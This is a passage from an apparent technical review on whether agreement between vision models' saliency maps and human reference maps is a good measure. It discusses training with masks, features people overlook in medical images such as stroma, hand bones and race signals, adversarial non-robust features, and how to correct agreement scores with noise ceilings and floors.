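The result also applies more to object boxes than to ClickMe maps, which pick out particular parts of objects. Pooling transformers with convolutional networks could also hide a correlation within each group, because scores are not comparable between the two groups. The finding is still evidence against using agreement to choose between different networks. It doesn't contradict the harmonizer result, which came from comparing versions of the same network.

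### "Right for the right reasons" under distribution shift

The harmonizer is one of a family of methods that use reference masks during training, with the aim of making models "right for the right reasons". These methods are mainly meant to help when a shortcut stops working. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested four of them on pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds, using the outline of the clothing as the reference mask.

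| Method | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Pictures that show only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when the clothing is missing |
| Invariance | A penalty for importance outside the mask |
| Alignment | A penalty for differences between the saliency map and the mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures that the network learns from, while invariance and alignment act on its saliency map.

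Dembinsky and colleagues added one of three shortcuts to the pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast. In the most biased version, the shortcut matched the class in 95% of training pictures. They tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut was random with respect to class.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on these pictures by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the map's importance inside the mask by up to 14 points. Someone judging the methods by agreement would have preferred those that did less to remove the shortcut.

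Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards relying on the clothing, especially when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly biased background. It helped less with the colour cast, because isolating the clothing doesn't remove a tint that also covers it.

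The gains in agreement depended on the saliency method. Agreement rose most reliably for plain gradients, which the training penalties used, and for related methods. It rose less, and less consistently, for LIME and other methods that hide parts of the picture. If the networks had simply started to rely more on the clothing, both kinds of map should have shown it. In one case with the corner square, combining all four methods made the network more accurate and less dependent on the square, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

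Even the modest gains in accuracy may overstate what a developer would get in practice. For every method, the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such pictures. The gains also appeared mainly where the shortcut was strong, and several came with lower accuracy on pictures where it still worked. That loss is expected because a network that relies less on a shortcut loses some of the correct answers the shortcut provided.

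The pictures were artificial, but earlier results on more realistic images are similar. Viviano and colleagues found that training with masks could help on shifted data and hurt when there was no shift. They also found that better-placed maps did not necessarily mean better accuracy on new data. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a map penalty can be useful when the reference has a sound causal basis. In their example, other researchers used the physical stress around a crack as the reference for a network that locates crack tips in materials.

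### Human maps against automatic masks

Boyd and colleagues, who worked on tasks with little training data, report larger gains than Dembinsky and colleagues. Their loss is a weighted sum of the classification error and the difference between the network's map and a human map. For faces and irises, the human maps came from people who judged whether an image was real or fake and marked the regions that supported their decision. For chest X-rays, they came from radiologists' eye movements.

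The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, for one of the three networks they tested. The automatic masks came from programs that outline the face, the iris or the lungs.

| Task | No maps | Automatic masks | Human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| Fake irises | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.762 |

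Most of the computer-generated faces in the test came from generators not represented in the training data, so the improvement on faces is evidence of better generalisation. Without human maps, training took 2.4 times as many iris images or 6.1 times as many X-rays to reach the same performance, and ten times as many face images were not enough.

The automatic masks account for almost half of the gain on faces, 40% of the gain on irises and 18% of the gain on X-rays. These masks show only where the face, iris or chest is, with no human judgement about which details matter. A second set of automatic face masks, labelled "fine", reached 0.670, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain on faces.

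Human knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the results on faces, because there is evidence that people can't recognise computer-generated faces. Boyd and colleagues used only annotations from correct answers, but people who guess between two faces are right half the time. The maps may have helped mainly by keeping the network's attention on the face instead of the hair and background. On X-rays, where the annotators were experts, the automatic masks produced a much smaller share of the gain, which fits the idea that radiologists' gaze reflects useful medical knowledge.

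More guidance from saliency masks doesn't always improve accuracy. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) varied how often a vision transformer received these masks during training. On mammograms, accuracy was 90.4% with masks in about 80% of training batches, 94.0% with masks in half and 92.8% with masks in about 20%. The percentages suggest a test set of roughly 83 images, so the best and worst results may differ by only three images. On a larger set of scene photographs, the results differed by less than one percentage point.

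Training with random masks would show how much of a gain comes from the extra guidance alone. The random masks have to match the true ones in everything except what they mark. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a control for a model that is rewarded during training for attending to the relevant part of a picture. The random mask covers the same total area as the true one and stays the same each time the model sees that picture. The model can therefore learn to attend to the random region, but it learns nothing about the picture's content by doing so. If the model improved as much with random masks as with true ones, the improvement could not come from what the true masks mark.

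### Training a transformer on human attention

Knights used a control with wrong maps in his experiment with SALICON, the mouse-tracking dataset. He trained a vision transformer with the loss

total loss = change in the network's final representation + λ × distance between its attention map and the human map

The term for the final representation helps the network retain what it has learned. Only the attention weights, about a third of the network's parameters, could change. These weights determine how much the network uses each patch of the picture.

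Agreement with people rose on all five measures that Knights used. Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Knights presents this as human-like attention without a loss of accuracy. It is a negative result for the argument from human vision, because the network was no more robust even though its attention became more like a person's.

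This result is not decisive, because the loss penalised changes to the representation the network uses to choose a label, which made similar accuracy likely from the start. SALICON also doesn't record what people need to recognise an object.

For the control, Knights trained a network with every picture paired with the human map of a different picture. This network agreed with people less closely than the one trained on the correct maps, but the shuffled maps had some of the same effects. In the original network, attention density was 0.021 higher on living things than on other objects. The difference rose to 0.025 with the shuffled maps and 0.029 with the correct ones, compared with 0.077 in people. Half of the increase therefore occurred without any information about where the living things were.

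Knights also applied the procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its maps and human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11. The training failed to make the network's attention more human-like, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that human-like attention makes convolutional networks less accurate.

### Older captioning designs that match people best

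Christian and colleagues compared models that write captions for pictures. In these models, an encoder processes the picture, and a decoder writes the caption one word at a time while giving different weights to different parts of the picture. The researchers paired each of two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two decoders, a Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that keeps a running memory of the caption so far. All four models had the same training data.

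They then compared the decoders' attention on 200 photographs with the gaze of 49 people. Some participants described the whole scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The table gives the decoders' agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between individual people. It also gives roughly how many of the 196 patches attention was spread over.

| Model | Agreement: whole scene | Agreement: person's attention | Patches attended to |
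|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 195 |
| ViT and LSTM | 83% | 81% | 195 |
| CNN and Transformer | 60% | 74% | 91–118 |
| ViT and Transformer | 47% | 57% | 121–148 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18–26 |

The LSTM models matched people best even though they spread their attention almost evenly over the picture. This is possible because the score was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the patches. A map that gives the most important patch barely more weight than the least important one can score highly if the order is right. A score that measured how concentrated attention was would favour the Transformer models.

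Christian and colleagues suggest another reason diffuse maps may do well. People have to look around a picture to find out what is in it, and a map that covers most of the picture can match some of that exploration. They also point out that the decoders differed in size, so decoder type may not be the only cause of the difference.

High agreement didn't require an advanced model. The CNN-LSTM model, with about 63 million parameters, scored about as well as Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, which have 7 to 9 billion. For descriptions of the whole scene, the CNN-LSTM model did no better than GBVS, a formula that marks areas that look different from the rest of the picture and uses no information about objects or language. A developer therefore couldn't use this score to tell whether a model understood what it was describing.

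Colin and colleagues tested whether agreement has a different benefit, making a model's features easier for people to understand. Across six vision transformers, they found no significant correlation between overlap with the regions people attend to and how well participants could locate or describe the features. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Recognising labels and modelling pictures

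Comparisons between existing models leave open whether agreement depends on the model's design or on what it learned to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the design and data fixed and varied the training objective. A discriminative objective rewards a network for predicting the label of a picture. A generative objective rewards it for learning which pictures are likely to occur at all. They combined the two as

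objective = α × generative part + (1 − α) × discriminative part

with the generative part rescaled so that both had a similar influence on training. An ordinary classifier corresponds to α = 0.

The network's maps agreed most with the ClickMe maps at α = 0.3. At α = 0, the network's maps were scattered and fragmented, and well above 0.3 they focused less on the parts that people had painted. The network's errors on distorted pictures were most like people's at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, and its uncertainty about ambiguous pictures was most like people's at 0.8.

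Adding some generative training to an ordinary classifier therefore brought both its maps and its errors closer to those of people, which gives the argument from human vision some support. But the maps were most human-like at a lower α than the errors were, so a developer who chose the network whose maps agreed best with people's would not get the one that behaved most like a person on distorted pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that this is because people pick out the features that best separate one category from another, though they have not tested this. They also warn that a more human-like model may reproduce human errors and overconfidence, and is not guaranteed to be robust.

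## Useful features that people do not mark

Human annotations leave out evidence for a label that people can't see or have never thought to look for. A model that uses this evidence will get a low agreement score even when its answers are right and its saliency map is faithful. A model that learns to rely on the same regions as people can miss this evidence too.

### Telling sex from an X-ray of the hand

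Radiologists generally agree that they can't reliably tell a patient's sex from a hand X-ray. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network to do it, using X-rays of patients aged 5 to 70. A program first removed written markers, which might have served as shortcuts, and everything else outside the hand and wrist. After training on 7,251 X-rays, the network correctly identified the patient's sex in 95.9% of 1,531 new ones.

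Two radiologists then guessed the sex for 50 hands. One, with 15 years of experience, was right 58% of the time, and the other, in the third year of specialist training, was right 46% of the time. They gave the same answer for 52% of the hands, close to the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. Yune and colleagues had picked hands that the network classified correctly with complete confidence, so the test can't measure how much better the network was. But it does show that the radiologists could not reliably tell the sex even from hands on which the network was most confident.

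The radiologists then examined class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, for another 50 hands and noted which places the maps highlighted. They could note several places per hand, and a place that both noted counted twice.

| Female hands | Count | Male hands | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint where the index finger's palm bone meets the wrist | 30 | Joint between the two forearm bones at the wrist | 31 |
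| The same joint for the middle finger | 24 | Growth plate and end of the radius, a forearm bone | 13 |
| Small bone near the base of the thumb | 18 | Knuckle of the middle finger | 9 |

They also studied 70 and 120 X-rays respectively, each with the patient's sex, the map and similar training images. They knew which joints to look at, but neither found a consistent difference between the sexes. When they repeated the original test, they scored 58% and 42%.

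A reference mask would have been worthless for this task. The radiologists' markings would have been close to arbitrary before they saw the maps. After seeing them, the radiologists could only have copied the highlighted areas, so the agreement score would have measured the network's agreement with itself.

Part of the signal may be something that people can measure but not judge by eye. Yune and colleagues cite an earlier method that determined adults' sex with 91% accuracy from eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones. That method doesn't apply to children, whereas the network's accuracy did not differ significantly between age groups. Yune and colleagues took all their X-rays from one institution, so the network might have learned a pattern specific to that institution. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, a later study with a different model,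 reports 94% accuracy for sex from hand and wrist X-rays, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Three questions behind "relevant"

A radiologist who marks the relevant part of a scan may leave out a region for very different reasons. The radiologist may not know that it contains any evidence. Or it may contain a clue that works only at this hospital, such as a label that staff put on scans from one ward. Or it may reveal something that should not affect the diagnosis, such as the patient's income. The mask has a 0 there in every case, so a low agreement score can't distinguish between them. Researchers need to ask three separate questions:

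1. **Does the feature predict the label?** Tests on new images from the same source can answer this, if the model sees only the feature or loses access to it.
2. **Will it go on predicting the label in use?** This takes images from other places and times, or edited images in which the feature no longer goes with the label.
3. **Is it permissible to use?** Accuracy can't settle this. The answer depends on the purpose, the law, professional standards and what the people affected could reasonably object to. Data on who receives the wrong results can inform it.

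### Tissue around a tumour

Pathologists grade breast cancer by scoring the epithelial cells, which form the tumour, on whether they form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing. This scheme goes back to 1928. It does not score the stroma, the supporting tissue around those cells.

Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, built a program that measures 6,642 features of both tissues. They used images from 248 Dutch patients to fit a model of five-year survival and tested it on 286 patients from Vancouver. In both groups, patients the model classed as high-risk had significantly worse survival.

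Eleven features contributed reliably to the predictions, eight from the epithelium and three from the stroma. A model with only the stromal features separated the Vancouver patients by survival (p = 0.004), as did one with only the epithelial features (p = 0.02). These results show that the stroma contained useful evidence. Beck and colleagues also consider the stromal model the stronger predictor, though the p-values alone don't establish that.

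People can see these features once someone describes them. Patients did better when large areas of stroma were separate from large areas of tumour cells, as in a normal breast. They did worse when the stroma contained dark spots such as the nuclei of inflammatory cells, and when spindle-shaped nuclei bordered more on round ones. Nobody knew the biological reason for the last association. Pathologists left the stroma out of the grade because of how the grading scheme developed, not because they couldn't see it. If they had marked only what determines the grade, a model that used the stroma would have scored low on agreement with their marks, even though the stroma predicts survival.

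The evidence that the model works at other hospitals is weaker than the Vancouver result suggests. Beck and colleagues had used images from both hospitals to train the step that sorts tissue into epithelium and stroma. When they trained it on only Dutch images, the model no longer separated the Vancouver patients significantly. The stroma may be just as informative in Vancouver, but the program first has to find it in slides that another laboratory prepared. The tissue samples were also only 0.6 mm wide, and two samples from the same patient led to the same risk group in only 69% of cases.

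### Backgrounds that help until they change

People who outline a bird or a fish leave out the background, although it often predicts the label. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and removed the objects. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified about 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

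Xiao and colleagues tested how much networks use the background when the object is present by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The new background came from a picture of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. Both versions have the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy reflects the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead.

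Removing the background's influence can also reduce accuracy. One network needed the background to classify about 35% of ordinary pictures correctly. Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary ones. People also use context, especially when an object is blurred. Whether a model should do so depends on where it will be used. Most boats in holiday photographs are on water, but a car's camera also has to recognise a boat on a trailer.

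### Patterns too faint to see

People can see a background even if they don't mark it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns people can't see, and that these patterns are real evidence about the label. They start from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer.

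In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f gives each picture x a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if it remains useful after the most harmful small change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if such changes can cancel or reverse its link with the label. To test whether these features alone are enough to classify pictures, Ilyas and colleagues followed these steps:

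1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network answers "cat".
4. Label the new picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Train a second network on these pictures and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
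|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new class for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new class is random, the visible object is almost useless for predicting the label, so the second network has to learn from the faint changes. Some visible evidence might still leak into the labels, but that can't explain the result in the last row, where every dog is labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like would classify real dogs as cats. The network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

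Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on these patterns. A saliency method that produces tidier maps would only hide the patterns.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They trained other networks on non-robust features taken from an ordinary classifier. On a set of small photographs, networks that learned from labels reached 65% of the accuracy they had with the original pictures. Networks that learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached 7%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 78%. This is good evidence against treating the faint patterns as part of what makes something a dog, but it doesn't overturn the finding that they predict the label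 for an ordinary classifier.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "bugs" that don't, so fooling a network doesn't prove that it relies on real evidence that people can't see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the predictive patterns are small fragments of features that people do recognise.

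Faint patterns often stop being useful when image quality changes. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. This training discourages reliance on non-robust features. They tested both kinds of network on ordinary medical images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

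| Training | Tissue slides | Damaged tissue slides | Retinal scans | Damaged retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Resistant to small changes | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The resistant networks did better on damaged images in four of the five datasets. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so a change of scanner might have a smaller effect. Mouton and colleagues also didn't train the ordinary networks on damaged images, which could have narrowed the gap.

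Faint patterns may cause errors on undamaged pictures too. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a resistant one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For 10.0% of the pictures, only the ordinary network was right, and for 4.3%, only the resistant one was. When the researchers removed fine detail from this 4.3%, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these pictures correctly. They conclude that the fine detail had misled it. Some of this improvement may be chance, because the ordinary network's accuracy on these pictures started at 0% and could only rise.

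### Patient race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they were not trained on.

The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, little better than chance, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues also couldn't trace the signal to any particular part of the image. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. The networks usually performed almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole, and they still worked on images filtered so heavily that radiologists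 couldn't tell they were X-rays.

Later studies suggest that part of the signal for race is technical. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it lies in the grey levels of the pixels rather than the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns's team could identify race from counts of those grey levels alone. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to the way staff take the X-rays, and *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes most of the networks' success to non-biological differences. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and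 sex worked at other institutions but those of race did not work well. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still identify race when all the training images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation.

The main concern is whether networks use race when they diagnose disease. Their ability to learn race doesn't prove that they use it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and tested how well a small classifier could recover race from its internal features. The table shows results for X-rays from a different dataset.

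| Input to the network | AUC for race | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Full X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| X-ray cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Only the lungs and a margin around them | 0.566 | 0.696 |

The diagnostic network contained much less information about race than the networks that Gichoya and colleagues had trained to predict it. Cropping slightly reduced this information on the outside dataset, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but made no difference on X-rays from the training hospital.

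Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic networks make little or no use of race. But in research described by MIT News (2024), the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest performance gaps between groups. This is a correlation between models, so it doesn't prove that race caused the errors.

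Those errors can do serious harm. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* studied cases in which a model wrongly calls a patient healthy, which can leave the patient without treatment. Black patients were more likely than White patients to be misdiagnosed this way. Sutariya and Petersen note that such differences tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases, so the cause remains in dispute.

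It could be wrong for a network to use race even if doing so made its predictions more accurate. If a disease is more common in one group, the network might raise its estimate for everyone in that group, so patients from different groups would get different readings even if their lungs were identical. Other personal information raises the same problem. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes a network that predicted patients' insurance status with an AUC of 0.70, possibly by using signs of age. Insurance status may help predict illness because it reflects income, but few patients would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

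### How the cases differ

| Feature and label | Does it predict the label? | Will it go on predicting? | Is it permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone pattern, for sex | Yes, from tests on new X-rays | Probably, but one network needs testing at several hospitals | Depends on why someone wants to know |
| Stroma, for survival | Yes, from two groups of patients | Possibly, if the program can identify stroma in new slides | Yes, because it is part of the patient's disease |
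| Background, for the object | Yes, from pictures without the object | Only while objects stay in their usual settings | Usually |
| Faint patterns, for the object or disease | Yes, from training on altered pictures | Often not, from tests on damaged images | Depends on whether someone must check the decision |
| Race, for disease | Weakly, since diagnoses and race are only loosely related in these datasets | Uncertain, because patients and equipment vary between hospitals | Generally not, for reading a finding from a scan |

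Agreement scores don't measure whether a model's evidence is legitimate. If the mask covers only the tumour cells, a model that uses the stroma scores badly, even though the stroma is legitimate evidence. If the mask covers the lungs, a model that uses race can score well, because the lungs also contain the racial signal. That signal is a shortcut inside the marked region, like the colour of a digit.

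### When recognisable features are worth a loss of accuracy

Defenders of human references can accept that people miss useful evidence and still prefer a model that relies on what people recognise, because somebody may need to check or contest the decision. In forensic cases, for example, experts use hand X-rays to estimate age. A second expert can examine a closed growth plate and disagree with an estimate based on it, but if the estimate is based on a pattern that nobody can describe, the person concerned has little to argue against.

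This argument can hold even on accuracy alone, if a reviewer can correct enough of the model's errors. Suppose that a network with unrecognisable features has accuracy a, and that reviewers can't improve on its answers. A network with recognisable features has a lower accuracy b, but reviewers can correct a share c of its errors without spoiling any right answers. The reviewed network is more accurate if

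c > (a − b) / (1 − b)

The results from Mouton and colleagues suggest how large c would need to be. On ordinary tissue slides, the ordinary network was 88.6% accurate and the resistant one was 76.1% accurate, so reviewers would have to correct more than 52% of the resistant network's errors to make it the more accurate of the two. On retinal scans, they would have to correct more than 38%. On the damaged images, the resistant network was more accurate even without a reviewer. These figures are rough guides, because resistance to small changes makes features more recognisable but doesn't guarantee that a doctor can judge them.

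The case for recognisable features therefore depends on three conditions. First, the model must actually use those features. A plausible saliency map doesn't establish this, and training against small changes doesn't ensure it, since Xiao and colleagues found that such training did not reduce reliance on backgrounds. Second, reviewers must be able to tell good uses of the features from bad ones. Third, they need the time and authority to overrule the model.

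Where people have a right to reasons, the argument can hold even if reviewers correct few errors. Someone harmed by an age estimate may reasonably demand reasons they can dispute, and how much accuracy to give up for this is a question of values. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would prefer a more interpretable model to a more accurate one, and propose asking clinicians about realistic cases.

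The argument is weak where a reliable test follows each prediction. If a network only selects patients for a biopsy, the biopsy shows whether they have cancer, and nobody has to judge the network's evidence to find out. Restricting such a network to familiar features could make it miss cancers. Its developers would still have to check for missed cancers among the patients it doesn't select, because those patients don't get a biopsy.

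## Annotator disagreement as measurement error

Some features are missing from a reference mask only because its annotators left them out. Another group would have produced a slightly different mask and therefore different agreement scores. The simplest approach is to treat differences between annotators as random error, like the scatter in repeated thermometer readings. This assumes that each image has a single true mask, which is not always the case. When an image does, formulas from psychological testing show how much of a low score comes from the annotators and how much from the model.

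### Estimating reliability from two halves

The model behind these formulas is

observed map = true map + random error

The true map is the average that an unlimited number of similar people would produce. It is true only in that sense, so if everyone overlooked a tumour, the true map would leave it out as well. Reliability then has an exact definition:

reliability = variance of the true map / variance of the observed map

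Variance measures how much the values differ from pixel to pixel. If the true map has a variance of 4 and one person's errors have a variance of 1, the observed variance is 5 and the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging the maps of four people cuts the error variance to 0.25, which raises the reliability to 4/4.25, or 0.94.

Nobody can observe the true map, so researchers estimate reliability from how well people agree. The split-half method works like this:

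1. Divide the annotators at random into two halves.
2. Average the maps within each half.
3. Correlate the two averages.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and take the mean correlation.

If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, only the true map can make the halves correlate. The result estimates the reliability of an average over half of the annotators. Researchers usually score models against the average over all of them, which is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the adjustment:

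new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and n is the factor by which the number of annotators is multiplied. Going from one annotator to four in the example above gives 4 × 0.8 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), which is again 0.94. Going from half of the annotators to all of them means n = 2, so the formula becomes 2r / (1 + r).

### Attenuation and the noise ceiling

Random error in a reference map lowers its correlation with any model. The error increases the spread of the reference values but adds nothing to what they have in common with the model's values. This weakening is called attenuation, and its size is

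observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A perfect model has a true correlation of 1, so the highest correlation it can be expected to show is √reliability, which is called the noise ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the correlation with an error-free reference. If the saliency method involves random sampling, its maps also have a reliability below 1, and the researcher has to divide by the square root of the maps' reliability as well.

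In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply these steps to ratings instead of maps. In 70 sessions, people rated 494 street photographs from 1 to 5 for how safe they would feel there. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The split-half correlation was 0.356, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.525, so the ceiling is about 0.72. (They report 0.737, which does not match the square root of 0.525.) Their program's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.262, or about 0.36 after correction.

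The same predictions correlated with individual ratings at only 0.125. The correlation with averaged ratings was higher because averaging had removed part of the raters' error. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A score of 0.35 would therefore be close to this limit in a study with one annotator per image, but far below it in a study with twenty.

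### Recalculating the ClickMe scores

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* corrects for disagreement among annotators in its comparison of 84 networks. For each picture, Fel and colleagues correlated a network's gradient map with the average ClickMe map. They also split the ClickMe players into random halves 1,000 times and found a mean correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. They then divided each network's correlation by 0.66. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38% after this correction.

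The raw correlation follows directly from these figures:

0.38 × 0.66 = 0.25

The networks' maps were compared with the average over all the players, so the relevant reliability is that of the full pool:

2 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66) = 0.80

The ceiling is √0.80, or 0.89, and DenseNet121 reached 0.25/0.89 of it, which is 28%.

| Network | Published score | Raw correlation | Share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
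| DenseNet121, the best match | 38% | 0.25 | 28% |
| ConvNeXt, the most accurate | 22% | 0.15 | 16% |
| Vision transformer trained on ClickMe maps | 72.6% | 0.48 | 54% |

The published percentages are higher than the corrected ones because they come from dividing by 0.66 instead of 0.89. A published score of 100% would mean that a network matches the average map as closely as one half of the players matches the other half. That is a reasonable comparison with people, but a perfect network would score higher, at 0.89/0.66, or 135%. The correction lowers every score by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking of the networks or the trade-off between accuracy and agreement.

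The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one map that another accounts for. DenseNet121 agreed best with people, and its correlation of 0.28 means that it accounts for roughly 8% of the reliable variation in their maps, much less than a reader might infer from "38%".

These figures depend on assumptions. The Spearman–Brown formula requires the two halves to be equally reliable and to have unrelated errors. ClickMe has only about 2.4 maps per picture, so one "half" may often be a single player's map, and its reliability depends on how careful that player was. The formulas also apply to ordinary correlations, but Fel and colleagues used rank correlations.

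Averaging over pictures adds a further approximation. Suppose the split-half correlation is 0.40 for one picture and 0.92 for another, so the mean is 0.66. The ceiling computed from that mean is 0.89, but computing a ceiling for each picture gives 0.76 and 0.98, which average 0.87. The difference is small, but it is one reason the 28% is an estimate and not a measurement accurate to the nearest percentage point.

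Having few annotators can make the uncertainty far larger. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates what share of the errors made by an emotion-labeling program no model could have avoided. The program labeled short texts, each of which had about 3.4 annotators. The estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the statistical method. An estimate of 0.38 leaves plenty of room for a better program, while 1.03 implies that this program had already passed the limit of what is possible.

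One safeguard is to report a range for the ceiling, as Tan and Deng (2026) do for brain recordings in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*. The method would also work for relevance maps. They first compare each person's data with the average over everyone, which gives a ceiling that is too high because that average includes the person's own errors. They then leave that person out of the average, which gives a ceiling that is too low because the average of the others still contains some error. Tan and Deng report their models' scores as a share of the lower figure.

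### Why a score also needs a floor

A ceiling shows how high a score could go, but not how much of that score a method could get without using the picture. In the ClickMe comparison, Fel and colleagues tested the average ClickMe map, a bright area near the centre that is the same for every picture, on pictures that had not contributed to it. Even so, only 42 of the 84 networks beat it.

The average map does well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. For the same reason, one half of the players' map of a dog would correlate somewhat with the other half's map of a truck. The split-half correlation of 0.66 includes this agreement, so only part of the range from 0 to the ceiling is evidence about which features matter in a particular picture.

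A fairer measure starts from the floor:

share of the gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) give an example with text in *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*. They asked language models to predict which sentences readers had highlighted in web articles, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by how near the top the models ranked the highlighted sentences.

| Method | Score | Score / ceiling | Share of the gap |
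|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sentences from the top of the article down | 0.241 | 54% | 0% |
| Best single language model | 0.348 | 78% | 53% |
| Half of the readers predicting the other half | 0.444 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the ceiling alone gives a score of 54% to a method that reads nothing. By the same reasoning, half of the 84 networks in the ClickMe comparison would score zero or less as a share of the gap, although all were trained to recognise objects.

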